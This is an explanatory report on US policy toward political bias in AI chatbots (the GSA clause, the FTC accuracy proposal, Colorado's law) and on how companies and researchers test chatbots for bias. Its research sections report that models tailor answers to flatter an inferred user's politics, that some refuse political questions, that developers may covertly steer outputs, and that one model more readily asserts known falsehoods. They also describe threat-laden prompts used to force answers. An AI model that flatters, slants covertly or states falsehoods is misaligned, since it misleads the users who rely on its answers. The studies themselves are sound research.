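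Contractors also argued that they can't guarantee the neutrality of a model they didn't make. Many of them build a product around another company's model or resell access to it. They can write their own system prompts, but they can't inspect the training data or change the underlying model, and large developers rarely negotiate terms with individual customers. In his earlier memo, Vought told agencies to take account of the limited information a reseller may have. The usual reply to the contractors is that a seller is responsible for its whole product, including the parts it buys from others, and can change suppliers if one is unreliable. This argument is weaker when only a few suppliers make the best models and none will promise neutrality.

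Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that some companies wanted to shift responsibility in opposite directions. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform accountable for models it doesn't control. Nvidia objected to placing duties on publishers of open models, who may never deal with the government or see its data. Both objections are reasonable, but accepting both in full would have left nobody responsible for an open model's answers. In the final clause, GSA kept the main contractor responsible, required only "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and applied the clause's duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The coalition had suggested a simpler solution, in which GSA would negotiate directly with the leading developers and publish a list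 of approved models.

The last major objection is that if a developer retrains its main model to satisfy a contracting officer, the change also reaches people who never use a government chatbot, much as Chinese companies' compliance training affects users abroad. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that even the final clause leaves some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than the drafts did.

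A developer can often avoid this by giving agencies a separate system prompt, which changes nothing for other customers. A 42-cent contract also pays too little to justify retraining a model. But a company might retrain one to gain the administration's goodwill, particularly if it also wants military contracts or fears regulation. So far nobody has shown that the order changed a consumer chatbot, and it would be hard to prove. In April 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it was already working to remove bias from its own. The administration has since moved beyond its own purchases, beginning with Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws in December 2025. The First Amendment objections to these later actions are stronger than those to the government choosing what to buy.

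## The FTC's accuracy proposal and Colorado's discrimination law

In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the FTC to explain when a state AI law that makes companies alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), he gave the example of a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems and said it could "force AI models to produce false results".

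Colorado and the FTC have conflicting views of what makes an AI system defective. Colorado's legislators consider a hiring or lending system defective if it puts a group, such as women or Black applicants, at an unjustified disadvantage. In July 2026 the FTC proposed that a developer who secretly adjusts a system to reduce group differences may be deceiving its users. A developer whose model disadvantages a group could therefore face a complaint from Colorado if it leaves the model unchanged, or from the FTC if it corrects the model without telling users.

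### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, passed the legislature in May 2024 and covered decisions with serious consequences, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. It required developers and the companies that used their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disadvantages people because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability.

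Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Rejecting a woman because she is a woman is disparate treatment. Requiring all warehouse staff to be six feet tall has a disparate impact, because the rule applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. US employment law generally allows such a rule if the employer can show that the job requires it. Under Colorado's law, a difference between groups was therefore a reason to look for discrimination, but not proof of it.

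The law never took effect. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and that the US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the law forced developers to discriminate, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On April 27, a federal court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law.

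In May the legislature repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them rights over them. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to PPC Land, the April court order also covers amendments to the original law, so enforcement of the replacement may also be delayed.

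The FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" its law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC's main remaining objection, as Arnold & Porter describe it, is that an AI company could be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. That liability might still push a developer to change a model's outputs, but the FTC's argument is weaker against the new law than the old one because a duty to tell applicants that software helped reject them doesn't create the same pressure.

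### The FTC's argument

The FTC's proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under Section 5, a company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a reasonable person about a matter that affects their decisions. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. Both are Republicans because Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

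The FTC begins its argument with advertising slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket". It concludes that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC says users have come to trust that promise, and cites Anthropic research in which more than 90% of users did not check a chatbot's answers any further.

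A developer misleads users if it trains its model toward an aim other than accuracy without telling anyone, because people who ask factual questions have no reason to expect this. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. The developer's motive makes no difference. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which reproduces part of the FTC's text, shows that the agency makes no exception for companies trying to obey a state law.

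A state can't require what federal law forbids, so the FTC argues that federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law to the extent that it makes a company deceive its customers.

The FTC does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits, so a chatbot could make thousands of them without breaking the proposed policy. However, a company that misstates how often they happen may be deceiving people, and even one deliberate distortion might break the policy. Some failures are hard to classify as deliberate or accidental. For instance, Google deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people but says it never intended the resulting images of Black Nazi soldiers.

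A developer can also pursue an unexpected aim if it tells users. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026) describes the proposal as targeting developers that steer a model away from a correct answer "without telling users". The FTC says that a line in the terms of service is not enough, and that the further a system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. It accepts that AI systems pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this. It exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

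The public had until July 31, 2026 to comment on the FTC's proposed policy statement. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal. Even a final version would not be a binding rule, since a policy statement only announces how an agency intends to apply existing law.

### Accuracy against group parity

Reducing a difference between groups makes a system less accurate in some cases and more accurate in others. If 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 800 in the first group and 600 in the second would do the job well, a perfect predictor selects exactly those people. The selection rates are 80% and 60%, a ratio of 0.75 (60 ÷ 80). Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb from 1978, officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

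To reach 0.8 without turning away anyone suitable, the employer would have to select 640 people from the second group. The extra 40 would all be unsuitable, because the predictor had already identified everyone suitable. Those 40 errors in 2,000 decisions would lower accuracy from 100% to 98%. The employer could also reach 0.8 by rejecting 50 suitable people from the first group, which would produce 50 errors.

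Suppose the model learned from performance records in which supervisors wrongly marked down 80 suitable people in the second group. If it reproduces those records, it selects only 520 people from that group and makes 80 errors.

| What the employer does | Selected from first group | Selected from second group | Ratio | Errors in 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a perfect predictor | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 0 |
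| Adds 40 unsuitable people | 800 | 640 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Uses a model that copies the faulty records | 800 | 520 | 0.65 | 80 |
| Finds and adds the 80 people marked down | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Adds those 80 and 40 unsuitable people | 800 | 640 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Adds 120 rejected people from the second group at random | 800 | 640 | 0.80 | About 160 |

Each suitable person the employer adds removes an error and each unsuitable one creates an error, so a correction raises accuracy when more than half of the people it adds are suitable. Adding only the 80 suitable people who were rejected makes the model perfect. Choosing at random from the rejected people doubles the errors, because only one in six of them was suitable. The ratio in the table is 0.80 both with 40 errors and with 160, so it can't be used to judge whether a correction was good.

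This example isolates the dispute but doesn't describe Colorado's law, which set no ratio and didn't require anyone to select unsuitable people. Real predictors are also imperfect, and an employer usually doesn't know which records are wrong. A developer who tested a corrected model against the faulty records would conclude that the correction had reduced accuracy, because the records list the 80 as unsuitable.

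If the predictor is perfect, the FTC is right that closing the gap reduces accuracy. Whether a smaller gap justifies 40 more errors is then a value judgment, and a vendor that sold the system as a predictor of job performance should tell the employer about those errors. But a vendor that corrects faulty records is doing what it advertised, which is not deceptive under the FTC's theory. The agency's examples give developers little help in telling the two cases apart.

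The FTC's proposal covers only undisclosed steering. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, overstates the proposal in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* when it objects that the FTC treats any attempt to reduce bias as making a system less accurate. Two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Michael Lawler, told the FTC that companies "must not falsify facts in the name of fairness" but also have to prevent discrimination, and asked how the final policy would allow for that.

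The FTC has since moved further from Colorado's position. In August 2026, its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* announced that the agency would stop bringing disparate-impact cases, and it listed the four-fifths rule among several "suspect methodologies". The FTC argues that differences between groups often have innocent causes and that fear of liability pushes businesses toward racial balancing. The perfect predictor supports the first point, since it fails the four-fifths test without treating anyone unfairly. But the agency might now miss problems like the faulty records. Supervisors may mark people down without meaning to discriminate, and an investigator who looks only for intent would have no reason to check the records.

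### The case for the proposal

The FTC's theory is easiest to defend with a commercial example. Suppose a company advertised an impartial shopping assistant but secretly trained it to recommend products from firms that paid. Few people would object if the FTC called that deceptive, and the company could not excuse itself by saying recommendations are opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical treatment has more at stake than a shopper. It is hard to see why a secret political aim should get more protection than a secret commercial one.

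Much of the proposal also rests on settled law. Bilal Sayyed, who once directed the FTC's policy planning office, criticizes most of the proposal's new ideas in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). But he agrees that Section 5 applies to AI, that a good motive doesn't excuse deception, and that fine print can't cure a misleading headline. He also wants the FTC to keep and expand its exception for honest mistakes. The agency had already acted against companies that claimed their AI could replace a lawyer or detect weapons.

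The remedy also looks modest, since a developer may pursue a social aim if it tells users. Users of most products get less disclosure than that. A person who knew that a hiring tool adjusted for group differences could ask how the adjustment worked or buy a different tool.

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, wants the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* quotes the group's claim that companies have programmed leading models to treat progressive values as neutral truths. The FTC's theory can't support a claim that broad, because models can acquire a political lean from their training text without anyone intending it. To use the FTC's argument, America First Legal would have to show that a developer deliberately steered a model and then hid it.

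### What the companies promised

The implied promise is the weakest step in the FTC's argument. The agency's own 1983 statement on deception requires outside evidence, such as a consumer survey, when an advertisement does not clearly make the claim the agency reads into it. Sayyed points out that the law also treats slogans like "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, or boasts that nobody takes literally. The FTC combined such phrases from several companies into one promise and attributed it to the whole industry.

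The companies made different promises. xAI advertises Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that these differences undermine the FTC's claim that consumers have no basis to expect anything except accuracy. A buyer can tell from Anthropic's slogan that the company has aims besides accuracy, but no one would expect altered historical facts from the word "safe".

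The FTC also cites no study of what users believe about how chatbots are trained. The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots' answers, but they might do so while assuming that developers balance accuracy against safety and politeness. The FTC accepts that such a balance is normal. It admits in a footnote that the exact line around bias "may be difficult to draw", but a company would need to know where that line is to comply.

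The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the FTC would struggle to prove deception because most chatbots already carry disclosures. That objection is less convincing because a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not disclose what the developer was trying to achieve.

The FTC bases its claim that developers might deliberately distort facts mainly on one news report about remarks by an Anthropic employee. CyberScoop found that the FTC's footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times but never mention Musk's changes to Grok. Those changes fit the FTC's theory better than any example it chose, because xAI marketed Grok as truth-seeking while instructing it to distrust the media. xAI could answer that it published the instructions, but most users never see them, so publishing them might not meet the FTC's standard for prominence.

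Sayyed makes a related complaint about the exemptions. When a chatbot refuses a request on safety grounds and nobody warned the user that it might, the developer's aims have also overridden the user's request. The FTC could reply that people expect chatbots to refuse dangerous requests but not to rewrite history. That is probably true, and a survey could test it. Sayyed wants the FTC to apply one rule to every undisclosed aim, whatever its politics, and to act only where it has evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them.

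### A ranking treated as a fact

The FTC needs an undistorted answer for comparison to show that a developer distorted one. Such an answer is hard to identify in cases like the one in Andrew Bailey's Missouri letters, which concerned chatbots that ranked Trump last on antisemitism. Any such ranking depends on how its author weighs the presidents' records.

Bailey could instead have tried to prove steering by finding an instruction or a set of training examples meant to push Trump down the list. That would have been evidence of a hidden aim whatever the right ranking was, whereas an answer that merely displeases an official is not.

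The FTC's policy would exclude the part of Bailey's complaint about the founding of the United States that a reference book could settle, which is the wrong dates. These are false statements, but the policy doesn't cover honest mistakes, so it would apply only if someone had trained a chatbot to get the dates wrong. The rest of his complaint, which can't be checked in a reference book, would remain.

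The FTC accuses Colorado of pressuring companies to steer their models toward an undisclosed aim. The companies would have done the same for Missouri if they had secretly ranked Trump higher to satisfy it.

Sayyed proposes to avoid such cases by limiting the policy to things an investigator can check, such as whether a system followed a constraint its maker had stated, consulted the sources it named, or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. A company that advertised presidential rankings drawn from a survey of historians but secretly used something else could then be guilty of deception. This version would catch fewer developers, but the FTC would not have to judge the ranking itself.

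### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits what the government can do about private speech, including speech it considers false. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social networks engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts, and that the government may not "un-bias" the result. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that choosing a chatbot's training data and instructions is the same kind of expression.

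They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent warning. Almost everyone would call that censorship. The FTC would probably answer, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing only misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

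Each argument holds in some cases. A newspaper that lies to advertisers about its circulation has no constitutional defense, and neither does a company that lies about how it trained a model. But to decide whether a company has put ideology ahead of the "best output," the FTC has to judge what the model said, which comes close to editing. The three groups think the FTC should go no further than the earlier AI cases, because each concerned a company's claim about what its product could do.

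It is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's outputs. The Supreme Court did not decide the question in *Moody*, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. The answer may also depend on how the output is used. An essay about reparations looks much more like speech than a score that decides who gets a job interview, and Colorado's law was about outputs like that score.

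The FTC's examples make its position harder to defend. It warns about "so-called 'equity'" and names "left-wing ideology", and courts are especially suspicious of rules that single out one side's opinions. The FTC also wrote the statement on Trump's orders. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later commission could use the same power over chatbots' answers on climate science or vaccines, and say they would oppose that too. Conservative and libertarian groups share the worry. The Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech but urges the agency to show restraint, and Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) says the Constitution does not allow a "Federal Truth Commission". Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had objected when NewsGuard, a private company with no power to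 punish anyone, graded the accuracy of the news.

Letting companies escape liability through disclosure raises a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can force people to say. The government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product. That would probably include a statement that a developer trained its model to give equal numbers of male and female examples, but requiring the developer to say it had put ideology ahead of accuracy would make it confess in the government's words. Sayyed thinks the FTC could solve this by promising to accept a plain factual description.

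The three groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts. Companies would be releasing existing text, so they wouldn't have to describe their own beliefs, and in a 2026 study 89% of participants supported some openness of this kind. Publication would have revealed the instructions behind some of Grok's answers. It would not reveal changes a developer made through training examples or ratings, as Rozado did with RightWingGPT, so it could supplement the FTC's approach but not replace it.

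A nonbinding statement can still affect speech if companies fear what might follow. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors notices calling certain titles objectionable, which led them to withdraw those titles. Developers who can't tell what the FTC would consider a distortion may similarly avoid anything it might dislike. The comparison isn't exact, since the FTC has not singled out particular answers the way the commission singled out particular books.

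### Whether the proposal can override Colorado

The FTC Act has no clause overriding state law, so the FTC has to show a conflict. Courts find a conflict when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. The agency devotes only a few sentences to this, and writes that a state law requiring deception "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

The FTC's disclosure rule undermines most of the argument that Colorado's law conflicts with Section 5. A developer could adjust a hiring model to comply with Colorado's law and tell its customers so, which would not be deceptive under the FTC's theory. Sayyed concludes that no real conflict exists, because Section 5 prohibits companies from misrepresenting what they do and doesn't regulate how they design their models. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the FTC has not identified any state law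 that requires a company to deceive people.

As a fallback, the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to federal law. Arnold & Porter suggest it might say these laws push developers into adjustments that are too complicated to explain fully to users. This is a fair practical concern, because a company may not be able to say exactly how an adjustment changed an applicant's score, and the FTC has not said whether a general notice that a system complies with discrimination law would be enough. But that is a reason for clearer guidance on disclosure rather than for overriding state law, and courts usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace state consumer-protection law.

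Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and American Banker notes that neither the president nor an agency can repeal it. If adjusting a model to avoid disparate impact conflicts with Section 5 when done to comply with Colorado's law, it presumably also does when done to comply with Title VII. But the FTC can't claim that one act of Congress preempts another. The administration argues more broadly that such rules are unconstitutional when they push employers to make decisions by race. In June 2026, the Justice Department's legal office reached that conclusion about federal pressure on employers. If the courts agree, Colorado's rules on group impact would be vulnerable regardless of the FTC's position on accuracy.

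An agency's opinion on preemption also carries limited weight unless it has gone through formal rulemaking, and courts no longer defer to agencies on what an unclear statute means. The FTC wrote in the first footnote of its August statement on disparate impact that the statement "does not preempt federal, state, or local laws". Sayyed wants the agency to replace its preemption claim with the narrower, little-disputed claim that obeying a state law is no defense for deceiving customers.

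No court has yet ruled on the FTC's theory, and there is no evidence that a developer has changed a model because of it.

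## How OpenAI, Anthropic and outside testers measure political bias

Federal agencies can now ask an AI vendor for the results of political bias tests, but researchers have never agreed on a standard test. OpenAI and Anthropic each published their own in autumn 2025 and reported good results for their latest models. Outside testers who asked these companies' models plain political questions have mostly found that the models lean left, sometimes strongly. Much of the disagreement arises because testers give the models different tasks and count different things in the responses.

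### Questionnaires written for people

For the first few years, testers mostly gave models questionnaires written for people. The most popular was the Political Compass Test, which Rozado and Agiza et al. used on their tuned models. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

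Chatbots often decline to pick an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, tried the statements on GPT-4, which gave no opinion on 52 of the 62. When they forced it to pick an option, it answered directly about 80% of the time. They were checking a widely reported paper that had found a strong liberal lean in ChatGPT. Its tests used an older model and asked in the same prompt how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that reversing the order of those two requests made the model agree with Republicans most of the time.

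Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had used the Political Compass Test and found that ten had pushed models to choose an option. They then tried several ways of pushing, ending with a prompt in which the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die unless the model picked one. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models stopped giving usable answers once the threats began. If a model takes a side only under such pressure, that side is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users.

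Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, its position on the test's chart moved by more than the distance between where the test's website had placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

GPT-3.5 nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. That consistency is reasonable evidence of which way a model leans, but it doesn't show how far the model leans or whether this year's version leans less than last year's.

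Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, tried to make models' answers more stable by supplying context. They showed a model how one member of the Swiss parliament had answered 60 policy questions, had it predict that member's answer to another question, and repeated this for other members. A model's bias on a question was its average predicted probability of "yes" minus the share of members who actually said yes. Over seven questions, the average size of this gap was 5 percentage points for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 29 for the smallest. The method checks models against real answers, but it measures how well they predict politicians, so a model that predicted both sides perfectly could still favor one when a user asked it a question directly.

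### The person who seems to be asking

Questionnaire results also depend on who the model infers is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. When the prompt contained nothing about the user, every model leaned left on all three tests. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of the 500 Pew questions that most divided the parties.

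The researchers then added one sentence before each question, introducing the user. When the user was "a conservative Republican", the answers were closer to Democrats' on only 14 to 43% of the questions. When the user was "a progressive Democrat", the share rose to between 85 and 93%. Introducing the user as a university AI researcher changed almost nothing, perhaps because the models already assume they are talking to one. When asked to describe the likely questioner, they named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted on 30 highly partisan questions, they picked the typical Democratic answer 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of itself may not match what produces its answers.

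Another possible explanation is that some models took on the role of a Republican, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" closely resembles the prompts people use to assign a model a role. But the researchers saw the same pattern, at a smaller size, with milder introductions from staff of the conservative Heritage Foundation and the progressive Center for American Progress, which are harder to mistake for a role. The adaptation is therefore probably real, though the size of the shift is uncertain.

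Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean under a bare prompt is also real, but they object to treating it as a fixed property of the model. A conservative who mentions his politics in a conversation may rarely see the left-leaning answers that auditors report. He may instead get answers adjusted to please him, a different fault that a bare questionnaire can't detect.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

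OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 prompts meant to resemble real use instead of multiple-choice questions. The prompts cover 100 topics taken from US party platforms and cultural issues such as gender roles. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal one to a charged conservative one. For the topic of the Mexican border, the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", and the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

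The versions are not mirror images. The mild liberal prompt about the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mild conservative one asks about the costs of an open border. Comparing the two answers would therefore tell a tester little. OpenAI scores each answer separately instead, looking for five kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | What loses marks |
| --- | --- |
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts |
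| User escalation | Echoing the user's slant and making it stronger |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out a side where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for just one |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

GPT-5, in its slower "thinking" mode, grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI wrote reference answers to check the grader against, and even those did not score zero. By this measure, the GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced a moderate amount, mostly personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation.

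Charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel's models also gave more one-sided answers to the Democrat, siding with Democrats on 85 to 93% of the questions, than to the Republican, where they sided with Republicans on 57 to 86%. Their models moved much further for the Republican, which seems to conflict with the first result, but a model that starts on the left needs only a small push in that direction to give a very one-sided answer.

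OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions, so the figure can't be compared with results from a test made up entirely of political questions.

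OpenAI built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. A falling score therefore shows that the models have become better at meeting the grading instructions as GPT-5 applies them, which may not match what a skeptical user means by fairness. None of the five kinds of bias is a factual error, so an answer can avoid all five and still be wrong. OpenAI rightly points out that an answer can also be slanted when every fact in it is correct.

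### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic measures even-handedness, meaning whether a model answers matching requests from opposing political sides with equal quality, depth and willingness. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health care policies. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

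Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models had the top scores, all within three points of one another and too close to rank. GPT-5 scored a little lower, and Meta's Llama 4 was far behind at 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt and GPT-5 without one, and had found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 might therefore have scored higher inside ChatGPT, although Gemini also ran without a system prompt and had the highest score.

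Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged the opposing view and how often they refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok to 9% for Llama. These scores can conflict. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a paragraph defending the other side, and a model that adds one to essays for both sides treats them equally but does a worse job for both.

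Anthropic's model graded its own answers, which could bias the results, so Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample as a partial check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise, but both models could be making the same mistake. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. More careful grading wouldn't settle whether such an answer counts as fair treatment, because that depends on what fairness means.

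Anthropic has continued to report these scores in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of the prompts, the fewest of the three, and acknowledged opposing views at nearly twice the rate of Sonnet 4.6. All the scores came from models running with Anthropic's public system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic encourages outside developers to copy that wording, but they don't have to.

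Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, also has a section on even-handedness. Elsewhere in the card, the company reports that the new model complies more often than recent Claude models when told to assert things it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. This change wouldn't lower the even-handedness score if the falsehoods helped both sides equally.

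### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's standard comes from its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI summarizes the rule on bias as "objective by default, with the user in control". On a contested topic, the model should describe the significant views fairly unless the user asks for only one. OpenAI applies a different rule to settled facts in its grading. A model loses marks for dismissing a user's politics but not for correcting a factual mistake, and it has to cover several sides only if more than one is "legitimate".

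Anthropic wants Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to make the best case for most viewpoints in words their supporters would accept. Claude should be accurate on every topic and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company trains toward, adds that this restraint doesn't justify false balance. The restraint is meant for questions like the ethics of abortion, and where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly.

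OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are similar, and both depend on distinguishing empirical claims from value judgments. Under both, someone must still decide when a fact is settled or a view is legitimate, and Facebook got that decision wrong about the laboratory leak.

The rules can also conflict. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A model can do that on abortion, but it is harder on factual questions when one party's supporters mostly accept the evidence and the other's mostly don't, because the accurate answer will sound like one party's position.

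### Asking readers, and counting arguments

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University had Americans judge which way answers from 24 models on 30 political topics leaned, with the models' names removed. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favor Democratic views.

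*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. On average, readers couldn't distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, so the result doesn't come only from conservatives finding the bias they expected. When the researchers tested newer models in late summer 2025, readers rated Grok the furthest left.

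The questions were mostly about values. One was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Readers saw a left-leaning slant in an Alibaba model's answer that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer was one-sided, since it left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter murder. But it contained no obvious false statement, so an attorney general would be wrong to report it as an error.

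The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral, and readers of both parties found the results less slanted and of higher quality. The new answers used words like "balance" and "complex" more often and were less committal. That suits the death penalty, but Hall acknowledges that it wouldn't suit every subject, because the answer that looks neutral to readers may not be the accurate one.

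In June 2026, The Washington Post reused questions from this study but sorted the arguments in each answer instead of surveying readers. The table shows the Post's results, taken from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, alongside the readers' ratings and Anthropic's scores. The testers used different versions of each company's models.

| Company | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test, 2025 | Readers' rating, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test, 2026 |
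| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 97% | Close to neutral | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | Second most left-leaning | 40% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | Left-leaning | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | Most left-leaning | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | Close to neutral | 70% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave one purely right-leaning answer. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. These percentages all match whole numbers of answers out of 30, so the difference between Anthropic and xAI is probably one answer.

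The Post's test limited the models' replies to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. Gemini fit both sides of an argument into its replies, but 30 words leave very little room for that, and few people set such a limit when they ask about health care. The limit probably made the test more like a forced-choice questionnaire than an ordinary conversation.

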